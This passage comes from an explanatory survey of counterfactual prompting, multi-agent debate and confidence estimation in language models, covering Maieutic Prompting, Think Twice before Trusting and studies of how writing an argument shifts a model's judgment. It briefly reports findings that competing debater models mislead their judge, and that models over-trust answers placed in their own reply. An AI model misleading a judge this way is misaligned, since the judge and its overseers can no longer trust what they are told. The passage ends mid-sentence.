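For the last set of scores, Weinzierl and Harabagiu averaged F1 over Accept and Reject, with equal weight for each. Answering directly, GPT-4 recognised 36% of the 304 accepting tweets and 78% of the 715 rejecting ones, or about 663 in total. With the rationales, it recognised 73% and 56%, or about 623. The score rose despite this drop because the improvement was in the smaller group, which counted as much as the larger one. On the vaccine tweets, both the score and the number of tweets recognised rose, the latter from about 885 to 1,305 out of 1,909.

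Bare arguments may help here and not on CommonsenseQA because the judge gives its reasons and verdict in a different order, or because the tasks differ. Many of GPT-4's mistakes were "no stance" answers for tweets that had one, especially on sensitive subjects. Asking the model to explain why a tweet accepts the claim makes it look for what the tweet implies, and the judge can check the explanation against the tweet. A general-knowledge question comes with no such text, so the judge has to rely on what the model learned in training.

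### Checking the claims inside the arguments

In *Maieutic Prompting*, an older method, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 explain why a statement was true and why it was false, then tested the explanations for consistency instead of asking a judge which case was more convincing. The name comes from the Socratic method of drawing out a person's beliefs and discarding those that lead to contradictions.

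One example asks whether Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. Given the opening "False, because", the model continues that Captain Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. The method then asks the model whether this explanation, *E*, is true and whether its negation is true. If the model calls one true and the other false, its answers are consistent and the method can keep *E*. If it gives the same verdict on both, it has to explain why *E* is true and why *E* is false, and the method repeats the test on those explanations. The method discards branches that are still inconsistent after two layers.

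Each explanation that passes gets a weight for how firmly the model believes it:

w(E) = [p(true | E) − p(true | not E)] / [p(true | E) + p(true | not E)].

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for *E* and 0.1 for its negation, the weight is 0.8. With 0.6 and 0.5, it is only 0.09. A second, smaller model checks which statements imply or contradict one another. A program then labels every statement, including the original question, true or false to satisfy as much of the total weight as possible. In the Kirk example, "Kirk is in *Star Trek*" has a high weight and contradicts "Kirk is in *Star Wars*", so the program marks the second statement false.

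The check for implications could also filter out arguments that are true but irrelevant. "Saturn rotates in less than eleven hours" doesn't imply that Saturn has the shortest day, so it should get no link to that answer and not count as support for it. Jung and colleagues tried replacing this check with a score based on how likely the model was to write the explanation for one answer instead of the other. An explanation can score well on this measure without supporting its answer, and accuracy on Com2Sense, a set of commonsense statements, fell from 72.5% to 65.6%.

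Two other comparisons on Com2Sense help show what assigned answers contribute. With only one layer of explanations, accuracy was 61.3%, practically the same as the 61.4% from a vote over 20 chains of thought. As in the debate experiment, forced justifications added little without a step that tested them. When the model wrote explanations without an assigned answer and the rest of the method stayed the same, accuracy was 68.4%, about four points lower than with assigned answers. Fang and colleagues didn't test a version that kept the critic and the reply but let the model choose the answers, so their results don't separate the benefit of assigned answers from that of criticism.

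The method can also give a wrong answer when its explanations are factual. Six language-processing specialists reviewed 50 questions that it answered wrongly. They read the explanations it had accepted as true and rated 42% of them as perfectly factual. Many of these questions had no clear-cut answer. The method also only works on true-or-false statements and needs access to the model's probabilities.

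### Arguing that an answer is wrong

A critic has to explain why an answer is wrong, and models in 2023 were surprisingly bad at a closely related task. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) tested process of elimination, in which the model picks the incorrect option and explains why it is incorrect. The model is not assigned an answer to defend, and it can do the task without writing anything false.

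The experiment used 500 questions from each of four datasets, cut down to two options so that identifying the wrong option also identifies the right one. GPT-3.5 and all the Llama 2 and Falcon models still did worse on every dataset when asked to eliminate the wrong option than when asked to choose the right one. With a chain of thought, GPT-3.5 got 93.7% on CommonsenseQA when it chose the right option and 85.3% when it eliminated the wrong one. Llama 2 13B, without a chain of thought, eliminated the wrong option only 26.6% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It must often have named the correct answer when the prompt asked for the incorrect one.

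Some of the explanations show how this happens. For a question about which biomolecule has no carbon-nitrogen bond, one model reasoned correctly that carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, then concluded that "carbohydrate" was the incorrect answer. Balepur and colleagues suggest that training text contains far more explanations of why an answer is right than of why one is wrong.

Eliminating options one by one lowered accuracy, since a mistake at any step permanently removes the right answer. Llama 2 70B scored 81.4% on five-option CommonsenseQA when it answered immediately and 70.6% when it first eliminated three options. Debate with assigned answers avoids this problem because the judge decides only after the debate ends.

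The critic's job is also easier in one respect, because its prompt names the answer to attack. But it has to attack the right answer as well. If its objections to every answer are equally damaging, right and wrong answers would again survive at similar rates, and its instructions don't discourage this. Letting the critic report that it found no serious fault might help, though Fang and colleagues did not test this.

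Some answers are also hard to argue against without solving the problem. Balepur and colleagues give the example of 2 + 2 × 2, where the only good way to show that 4 is wrong is to calculate that the answer is 6. If the model can't solve such a problem, its critique will fail too.

### Reasoning models

No published study appears to have tested counterfactual multi-agent debate on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence, from other kinds of debate, gives little reason to expect large gains.

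*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested ordinary debate, without assigned answers, on Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The model changed its answer 2.2% to 6.1% of the time, compared with 42% to 90% for non-reasoning models of similar size. On one benchmark, a single copy got 85% right, a vote of ten copies got 86%, and debate got 90%. Debate used 21,472 tokens per question, nearly fifteen times as many as the single copy. On another test, some copies abandoned correct answers during debate, and the share of questions for which at least one copy had the right answer fell from 75% to 73%.

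If an advocate with an assigned answer gave way as rarely as these copies did, nearly every case would survive, and survival would be almost no evidence that the answer was correct. But such an advocate may give way sooner, because these copies were defending answers they had reached themselves, and a reasoning model that has to defend a falsehood may notice the problem. The judge could still learn from the content of the exchange.

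Debate's gains over voting look small in other recent work too. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which used openly available models, debate beat voting only slightly on average, because the answers it corrected were largely offset by right answers it made wrong. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared several forms of debate and found that models did better when they shared and revised their answers than when they argued as opponents. Some of the adversarial designs did worse than a single model.

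Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*. When debaters compete to win, they mislead the judge, because the debate becomes what game theorists call cheap talk, where speakers can say anything without penalty, true or not. In the terms used above, a debater who is equally persuasive on either side has a ratio of one. The researchers also found that debaters who aim for agreement drop useful objections too early, which is the problem that assigned answers are meant to solve. Their own protocol, in which debaters work together to find the truth, did better than both of these approaches.

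Some researchers have moved away from assigned positions. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes debates between the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 on questions of cause and effect, in which each model could change its answer if the other persuaded it. The design follows an earlier finding that defending assigned stances may lower performance. The debates have no judge, so the study doesn't test what a judge could learn from two fixed positions.

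*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to assigning debaters their answers. One debater must defend the model's first answer, while the other must disagree and propose an alternative. Because the second debater chooses that alternative itself, the debate can't include an answer the model would never think of. Turning on the models' thinking mode changed little about the balance of cost and accuracy among the methods the paper compares.

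A proper test on current models would give voting the same number of tokens as the debate. It would also report results separately for questions where every sample gives the same wrong answer, since those are the errors that assigned answers are meant to expose.

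## Using the arguments to estimate confidence

Sometimes a user already has an answer from the model and needs to know whether to act on it, check it or discard it. The user can then use the forced justifications to decide how far to trust this target answer, rather than to replace it.

### How Think Twice before Trusting works

Li and colleagues designed Think Twice before Trusting to estimate a model's confidence in its answers. It uses only the model's text, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

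1. The model answers the question in the ordinary way, and this target answer stays fixed from here on.
2. In a separate call for each candidate, including the target, the model justifies that candidate as the correct answer.
3. A new prompt contains the question, the options and all the justifications, labelled "Possible explanation 1" and so on. It asks for as many guesses as there are candidates, with a probability for each guess and no other text.
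4. The user repeats step 3 with the justifications in a different order, then averages the probabilities that the model gave the target answer.

If *p*ₘ(a) is the probability that the model gives target answer *a* when it reads the justifications in order *m*, and there are *M* orders, the confidence score is

c(a) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(a).

Suppose that the planet question from the first section has only three options, and the model first answers Saturn. These invented numbers show how three orders might turn out:

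| Order of the justifications | Jupiter | Saturn | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn, Earth, Jupiter | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Earth, Jupiter, Saturn | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Jupiter, Saturn, Earth | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The score for Saturn is (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.40, so the user should check the answer before relying on it. Jupiter has a higher average, 0.53, and a user could switch to it, but Li and colleagues leave open whether switching would improve accuracy.

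In this example, each justification appears once in each of the three positions. Li and colleagues used only two orders, the original and its reverse. That takes less computation, but with three or five candidates the middle justification stays in the middle both times.

The final prompt also doesn't show which answer the model gave first, which should limit the effect of ownership bias.

### Results with GPT-3.5

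Li and colleagues tested the method on 300 questions from each of six datasets. The task in IMDB and Flipkart is to classify film and product reviews, respectively, as positive or negative. SNLI and HANS test inference between sentences, and CommonsenseQA and PIQA test everyday knowledge. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Confidence score | IMDB | Flipkart | SNLI | HANS | CommonsenseQA | PIQA |
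|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 30 sampled answers | 65.5 | 71.4 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| Agreement among 30 sampled chains of thought | 75.6 | 72.8 | 66.7 | 59.4 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Guesses with probabilities, no justifications | 82.8 | 79.3 | 63.6 | 53.3 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| The same, averaged over five prompts | 87.7 | 76.4 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 78.7 | 87.9 |
| Think Twice before Trusting | 87.9 | 81.3 | 77.9 | 69.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
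| Think Twice, averaged over four prompts | 88.1 | 74.2 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 84.4 | 90.3 |

Think Twice scored higher on every dataset than asking for the same guesses and probabilities without justifications. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC rose from 69.4% to 83.5%.

The strongest competing method used no arguments. It collected guesses and probabilities from five prompts that differed in layout and option order, then averaged the results. It beat Think Twice on HANS and PIQA and practically tied with it on IMDB. All three datasets have two options per question, so Think Twice takes four calls on them, compared with five for the other method. Think Twice led by nine points on SNLI, which has three options per question, and by five points on CommonsenseQA, which has five. Users with a two-option question may therefore gain as much from varying the prompt as from requesting arguments.

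The smaller differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 answered about 95% of the IMDB questions correctly, so its AUROC depends on only about 15 wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, with about 87 wrong answers, the margin of error is four or five points either way, which is more than the gap between Think Twice and agreement among chains of thought. Think Twice used fewer calls, however, with seven compared to 30. *Cycles of Thought* (2024), by a separate group, re-implemented Think Twice and got a slightly lower AUROC on CommonsenseQA than Li and colleagues had reported.

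Scores can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by score and average the gap between each group's mean score and its share of right answers. Think Twice had the lowest calibration error of any single method on five datasets, including CommonsenseQA, where its error was 0.9 percentage points. On SNLI its error was 15.7 points, even though it ranked answers there far better than its rivals.

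### Where the gain came from

Li and colleagues also changed what the final prompt contained. The first row below repeats the scores without justifications, and the last row is the full method.

| Contents of the final prompt | IMDB | Flipkart | SNLI | HANS | CommonsenseQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 82.8 | 79.3 | 63.6 | 53.3 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| Ordinary chains of thought | 72.4 | 76.6 | 67.1 | 53.7 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
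| One forced justification per prompt, scores averaged | 86.5 | 79.5 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 80.3 | 84.0 |
| All forced justifications, in one order | 75.9 | 71.7 | 70.6 | 60.7 | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| All forced justifications, in two orders | 87.9 | 81.3 | 77.9 | 69.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 |

For the second row, they replaced the forced justifications with the same number of ordinary chains of thought, in which the model chose its own answers. On HANS, the AUROC dropped from 69.9% to 53.7%, about the same as with no explanations, so the reasoning text alone did not help.

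On CommonsenseQA, ordinary reasoning alone raised the AUROC from 69.4% to 78.7%, about two-thirds of the total gain, and assigning the answers added the rest. But on the two review datasets, ordinary reasoning produced worse scores than no reasoning, probably because the chains of thought mostly reached the same answer. The final prompt then contained several arguments for the target answer and none against it, which would raise confidence in both right and wrong answers.

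The arguments also worked better together in one prompt. When the researchers put each justification in a separate prompt and averaged the resulting scores, performance fell to 54.1% on HANS and 68.5% on SNLI. This variant did slightly better than the full method only on PIQA.

#### The order of the justifications

With only one order, the AUROC fell to 60.7% on HANS and by about twelve points on IMDB, but barely changed on CommonsenseQA. On both review datasets, using a single order was worse than giving the model no justifications.

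Two PIQA questions in Li and colleagues' paper show how this happens. One asks how to repair a torn shirt. Both options involve sewing the tear, but the correct one includes turning the shirt inside out first, which hides the stitches. GPT-3.5 chose the wrong option with a confidence of 0.7. Its confidence in that option was 0.6 when the justification for it came first and 0.3 when it came second, an average of 0.45. The other question asks whether to dampen a sponge before wiping dog hair off a couch. GPT-3.5 wrongly chose the damp sponge, also with a confidence of 0.7. Its confidence in that option was 0.3 when the justification for the dry sponge came first and 0.7 when it came second.

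In all four runs, the model preferred whichever answer was justified first. A user who tried only one order of the sponge arguments could therefore have got either answer, depending on the order. Two hand-picked questions can't show how common this is, but they illustrate why averaging over both orders helps. If coming first adds some amount to an answer's probability and coming second subtracts the same amount, the two effects cancel in the average.

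Averaging two different readings may also help by breaking ties between confidence scores. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, which makes ties common. Li and colleagues' experiments don't separate the effect of breaking ties from that of cancelling order effects.

### Where the method did badly

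With GLM-4 on CommonsenseQA, Think Twice had an AUROC of 72.5%, almost the same as the 72.3% without justifications. Agreement among only five sampled chains of thought reached 83.1%. But with GLM-4 on HANS, Think Twice reached 82.0% and agreement 66.4%, so Think Twice's failure with this model was specific to CommonsenseQA.

Li and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and multiple-choice dataset, including those with Gemini 1.0 Pro, which often justified its own choice instead of the assigned answer. Adding justifications to the request for probabilities improved the ranking in eleven of the twelve, but Think Twice on its own beat every method without justifications in only five.

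Another result may matter more for current models. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 produced the target answers directly. When Li and colleagues instead used the majority answer from its sampled chains of thought, Think Twice's AUROC on CommonsenseQA fell from 83.5% to 75.0%, close to the 74.3% for agreement among those chains. Reasoning beforehand may already have corrected many of the errors that the justifications would have exposed. On HANS, Think Twice still did better, at 69.2% against 57.8%.

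The method also assumes that only one candidate is right. If the question is "Name a noble gas" and the candidates are neon and argon, a good case for argon lowers the score for neon, though both are correct. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured this problem in Llama 3.1 70B without asking it for justifications. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the model's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its average confidence fell from 81.9% to 56.9% when it was asked for its top guesses with probabilities. Think Twice asks for probabilities in the same format, so it probably has the same weakness.

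### Withholding doubtful answers

The simplest use of a confidence score is to set a cutoff and withhold every answer below it, or send those answers to a person. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs *L* points, and a withheld one scores zero. Giving an answer with confidence *c* then earns c − (1 − c)L points on average, which is positive when

c > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the cutoff should be 0.75.

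Li and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 on every dataset except SNLI, where they used 0.25. The last column of the table is calculated from their rounded figures.

| Dataset | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers kept | Share of answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Flipkart | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| SNLI | 62% | 74% | 76% |
| HANS | 62% | 69% | 80% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71% | 81% | 81% |
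| PIQA | 86% | 94% | 89% |

On CommonsenseQA, the cutoff withheld roughly 19% of answers, and about 70% of those were wrong. But the score can't identify a wrong answer if the model rates the argument for it as convincing, and nearly a fifth of the answers the cutoff kept were wrong.

A higher cutoff makes the remaining answers more accurate but discards more right ones. When Li and colleagues withheld the half of the answers with the lowest scores, accuracy rose by about 10% to 30% on most datasets and reached 100% on IMDB. On CommonsenseQA, where 71 of every 100 answers were right, withholding half discards at least 21 of those 71.

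The formula for the cutoff works only if the scores are well calibrated, and a cutoff that suits one subject may fail in another. *Jev-ToM* (2026) applied a cutoff of 0.90 to the answers of a decision model called Jev on several tests of reasoning about people's beliefs. On two of the tests it kept about 47% of the answers, of which 1.8% were wrong on one test and 34.9% on the other. It is safer to run the method on a few hundred questions with known answers, find the cutoff that gives the accuracy you need, and then check it on questions that you didn't use to choose it.

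### Whether the arguments still help

Newer methods often consider alternatives without arguing for them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had a model generate alternatives to its answer, then asked separately how confident it was in each one. Leaving aside their correction for alternatives that overlap, the score is

c(a) = p(a) / max(1, Σ p(b)),

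where the sum covers the target answer and all the alternatives. A model that gives Saturn 0.9, Jupiter 0.6 and Earth 0.3 in separate prompts has a total of 1.8, so its score for Saturn drops to 0.5.

They ask about each candidate separately because a model given all the candidates together can use arithmetic to make its probabilities add up to one, which hides that it would have accepted several of them individually. This objection applies to Think Twice, whose final prompt lists every candidate.

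With Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, dividing by the total raised the AUROC from 81.7% to 85.3%, and averaging the result with agreement among samples raised it to 87.9%. But both methods used token probabilities. A text-only version of the combined method reached only 60.5% with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, while agreement among ten samples reached 75.0%.

Another approach is to suggest an alternative answer and see whether the model changes its own. Xiong and colleagues did this in 2023 with hints such as "I think the answer might be", and *CaliDist* (2026) uses prompts that assert an alternative or encourage the model to consider one. When Li and colleagues tried misleading hints on GPT-3.5, the AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 71.4%, twelve points lower than with Think Twice, which uses full arguments.

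Merely listing the alternatives can increase over-trust. Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether its own answers were correct. Only 48.0% were, but its average confidence was 79.3%, and this rose to 88.1% when the prompt also listed other candidate answers.

Reasoning models consider alternatives without a special prompt, and this seems to improve their confidence estimates. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, removed the explored alternatives and retraced steps from the chains of thought of a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The AUROC of its stated confidence on trivia questions dropped from 78.2% to 73.4%, and its calibration error rose from 4.2 to 16.1 points. This supports the idea behind Think Twice, that weighing other answers makes a model's confidence in its first answer more accurate. It also suggests that a reasoning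 model already gets some of this benefit. But the model chose these alternatives itself, so they may not include the right answer when it has a firm misconception.

Stated confidence is also a much stronger baseline for newer models than it was for GPT-3.5. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was better than agreement among ten samples at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on all six reasoning, coding and image-question tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the AUROC was 85.1% for stated confidence and 74.9% for agreement.

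Their own method adds the model's track record. It finds 50 similar earlier tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how often the model was right. The model then reads these records and states its confidence again, and the method averages the two figures. This raised Sonnet's AUROC by less than a point on MMLU-Pro, but from 67.0% to 84.1% on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy by 4.8 points on average across four models and nine tests. Unlike Think Twice, the method needs a store of graded past answers.

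None of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared makes the model justify rival answers, so there is no direct evidence of what forced justifications would add to a current model's stated confidence. The justifications would probably add less than they did for GPT-3.5, because Think Twice kept little advantage on CommonsenseQA once the target answers came from reasoning. They could be most useful for errors that a model repeats in every sample.

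A user can find out whether the justifications are worth the extra calls by scoring the same graded questions with and without them. The comparison should include averaging over several prompts without justifications, because that method beat Think Twice on HANS and PIQA.

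## How arguing for an answer shifts the model's own judgment

In the methods described so far, a model reads forced justifications before it gives a verdict or a confidence score. The arguments are meant to help it judge, but merely spelling out an argument can make its conclusion seem more likely. Psychologists found this effect in people long before language models existed, and also found ways to reduce it.

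### Explaining an outcome makes people believe it

In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Ross, Lepper and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain something the patient had done later in life, such as committing suicide or running for political office. The researchers then told them that the event was made up and that nobody knew what had happened to the patient. They still rated the event as more likely than people who had not explained it did. The same happened in a second experiment, where participants knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

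In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler reviewed this research and argued that people who explain a hypothesis temporarily assume it is true. The assumption affects how they see the problem, how they interpret the evidence and what further evidence they look for. Some of these effects persist when they later estimate how likely the hypothesis is. Counterfactual prompting means asking a model to make the same kind of assumption.

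Asking people to be fair does little to reduce bias. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the study on their own side more convincing and became more extreme in their views. Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no real difference. The bias largely disappeared among other participants, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

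Hirt and Markman (1995) found in *Multiple Explanation* that the alternative need not be the exact opposite. Participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event, then estimated how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias towards the first, provided that people found the second plausible. If models behave similarly, arguing for an implausible option will do little to offset an argument for a tempting one.

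However, a user can delete a model's argument or start a new conversation, whereas someone who has written an explanation can't forget it on request.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tests OpenAI's GPT-4o with a classic experiment on attitude change. In the human version, people write an essay for a position they oppose and then report their own view, which often moves towards the position they argued for.

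The main study consisted of 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against the Russian president Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. For half of the Putin essays, the researchers assigned a side. For the other half, they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but added that they already had more essays of one kind and would find the other more useful.

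The next prompt described the task as unrelated. It told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay but to give its "true perceptions" from its broad knowledge. It then asked for ratings of Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales.

The table shows how far the ratings moved toward the essay's position, compared with the control group's ratings. The shift is measured in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

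| Essay | Prompt demanded it | Prompt suggested a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Against Putin | 1.4 | 1.8 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 2.0 means that Putin's rating is higher in a randomly chosen conversation with a favourable essay than in a randomly chosen control conversation about 92% of the time. The essay still raised the ratings despite the instruction to disregard it.

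These values of *d* are far larger than psychologists usually get with people, but the comparison is a little misleading because repeated runs of one model probably vary much less than people do, and a small spread makes *d* large. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favourable essay than after choosing to write an unfavourable one, and rated his impact on Russia two points higher. Those are substantial changes on a seven-point scale, but not a complete reversal. The researchers got similar results with essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt.

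Counterfactual prompting assigns the model an answer, so it is closer to the condition that demanded an essay than to the one that suggested the model had a choice. Relative to the control group, the demanded essays still shifted the average rating about three-quarters as much as the essays written with a suggested choice.

#### Why the suggestion of a choice mattered

In the usual account of the human experiments, people who are ordered to write an essay can attribute it to the orders, so they have no reason to change their minds. Those who think they chose to write it need another explanation, and may conclude that they agree with the essay more than they had thought. Lehr and colleagues see the extra shift in GPT-4o as a functional counterpart of this process, and even of a human sense of self, though they don't claim that the model is conscious.

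They also checked whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it had a choice. Claude 3.5, a model from Anthropic, rated all 600 Putin essays for quality and for how positive they were about him. Adjusting for those ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

The human finding is less secure than it once seemed. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories. Writing the essay changed people's attitudes, but the researchers found no significant difference between people given high and low choice. The effect of choice on GPT-4o may therefore be closer to the textbook description of people than to how people actually behave.

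### The dispute over context

A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o was continuing the text in front of it, since several hundred words of praise for Putin make further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the shift. They argue that it can't explain the effect of choice, because a tendency to continue in the same tone should not depend on whether the prompt suggested that the model had a choice.

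Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject that argument. The words suggesting a choice are also part of the context, and small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's output. In their view, the original study does not show that this change in wording differs from those arbitrary changes.

They also repeated the first, smaller study from the original paper three times, first in the ordinary chat interface, then through the programming interface, and finally with the whole exchange pasted into one message that labelled each part as the user's or the model's. Sometimes the model wrote the essay, and sometimes the user's message supplied it. The ratings moved towards the essay's position in every version.

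This is good evidence that an argument can affect a model's judgment even if the model didn't write it. It doesn't explain the effect of choice, because the study they repeated had no group in which the prompt required an essay. Their claim that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's is also too strong, because experiments described below found that the apparent author of an answer can make a considerable difference.

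Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had only ever described GPT-4o as mimicking human dissonance, and had said that their results don't indicate sentience. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them. The two groups still disagree about how to explain the shift, but both found it.

### Changed belief or continued text

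GPT-4o's answer about Putin changed because the essay *e* was still in the conversation, so the model answered from p(a | q, e) instead of p(a | q). A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so GPT-4o acquired no lasting new belief. If the user deletes the essay and asks again, the model will answer from p(a | q), as it would have before.

It is unclear what the essay changed within the conversation. It may have made favourable words more likely whatever the question. Or the model may have used the essay's claims as information, in which case other answers that depend on those claims should change too. The ratings can't distinguish these possibilities, because the model is asked for praise or blame right after an essay full of one or the other. The experiments in the table could help tell them apart.

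| Experiment | Expected result if the model continues the tone | Expected result if the model uses the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the essay with an equally enthusiastic one about a national park | Ratings of Putin still rise | Ratings of Putin stay the same |
| Ask for a figure that the essay's claims bear on, such as Russia's economic growth | The estimate barely moves | The estimate moves in the direction the claims imply |
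| Keep the tone but replace strong arguments with irrelevant ones | The shift stays the same | The shift shrinks |

The control essay about the normal distribution is neutral in tone, so the original study couldn't make the first comparison. Another experiment could keep the essay the same and change only its stated author. Neither explanation in the table predicts a larger shift when the essay is presented as the model's own, so finding one would suggest that the model also tends to stay consistent with what it has said.

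*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the arguments themselves matter. The researchers had Google's Gemma 2 play participants in simulated versions of classic psychology experiments. In one, the participant spends half an hour turning pegs on a board and then gets a small payment to tell the next person that the task was enjoyable. When the model simply played its part, it showed no attitude change in any of the experiments. Its attitudes did change when the researchers added reasoning steps based on psychological theories, such as looking for a conflict between attitudes and behaviour and then resolving it.

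So a contradiction between what the simulated person thought and did was not enough to change Gemma 2's answers, while GPT-4o had a long, persuasive text in its context. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differed and the researchers adjusted the simulations by hand until the versions with added reasoning steps reproduced the human results.

Under both explanations, keeping one-sided arguments out of the judge's context should make its verdict more reliable. The explanations differ on whether better arguments would help. If a model only continues the tone, the judge will follow a bad argument as readily as a good one, and comparing forced justifications would be pointless. The results in the previous sections suggest that the content has some effect, at least when the judge also reads criticism.

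### Answers that appear as the model's own

In a chat, special markers separate the user's words from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on which of the two it is attributed to. They took four-option questions from MMLU, placed each option in turn in either the model's reply or the user's message, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct.

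The researchers put all four of these answers, including the three wrong ones, into the model's reply, much as a user might start the reply with "The answer is Greenland because". The model hadn't necessarily chosen any of them, so the test measured the effect of where the words appeared, not the effect of any decision the model had made.

The experiment used six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and later OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table shows how much higher average confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer appeared in the model's reply.

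| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model calls the answer true | 16 | 8 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 18 | 11 |
| Verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 22 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the average total for the open models ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the user supplied the same answers, the total ranged from about 135% to 243%. A user who moves the answer into their own message can therefore expect the model to over-trust it less, but still considerably.

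The ownership bias varied greatly between models. Measured by stated percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and less than two for the larger Llama. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the prompts asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and TruthfulQA, where it averaged eight to eleven points.

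Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own reply than when it comes from the user, even though models often defer to users. They suggest that the model treats an answer's presence in its own reply as a sign that it had good reason to give it. In counterfactual prompting that inference is wrong, because the user picked the answer.

The researchers measured calibration but not AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A uniform bias would leave AUROC unchanged, but this bias varied between answers. Some wrong answers got a confidence near zero when the user supplied them and as much as 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer to the user's message may therefore improve the ranking too, though that still needs a direct test.

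### Attachment to an earlier answer

A model may also stick to an answer that it actually gave. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either still visible or replaced by "xx". The second prompt also included advice attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

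Across all kinds of advice, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its original answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. With its original answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, also kept their original answers more often when those answers were visible.

The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, and its attachment to the answer disappeared. Gemma departed from the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference well within chance. So Gemma didn't simply favour whatever answer was in the prompt. It didn't blindly copy its own answers either, because on a trivial task (picking the even number) it usually rejected a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its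 own.

#### Too much weight on disagreement

Crediting the answer to another model may seem an easy fix, but the same experiments revealed an opposite error. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with what Bayes' rule would give. Suppose that its initial confidence is 80% and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The confidence should drop to

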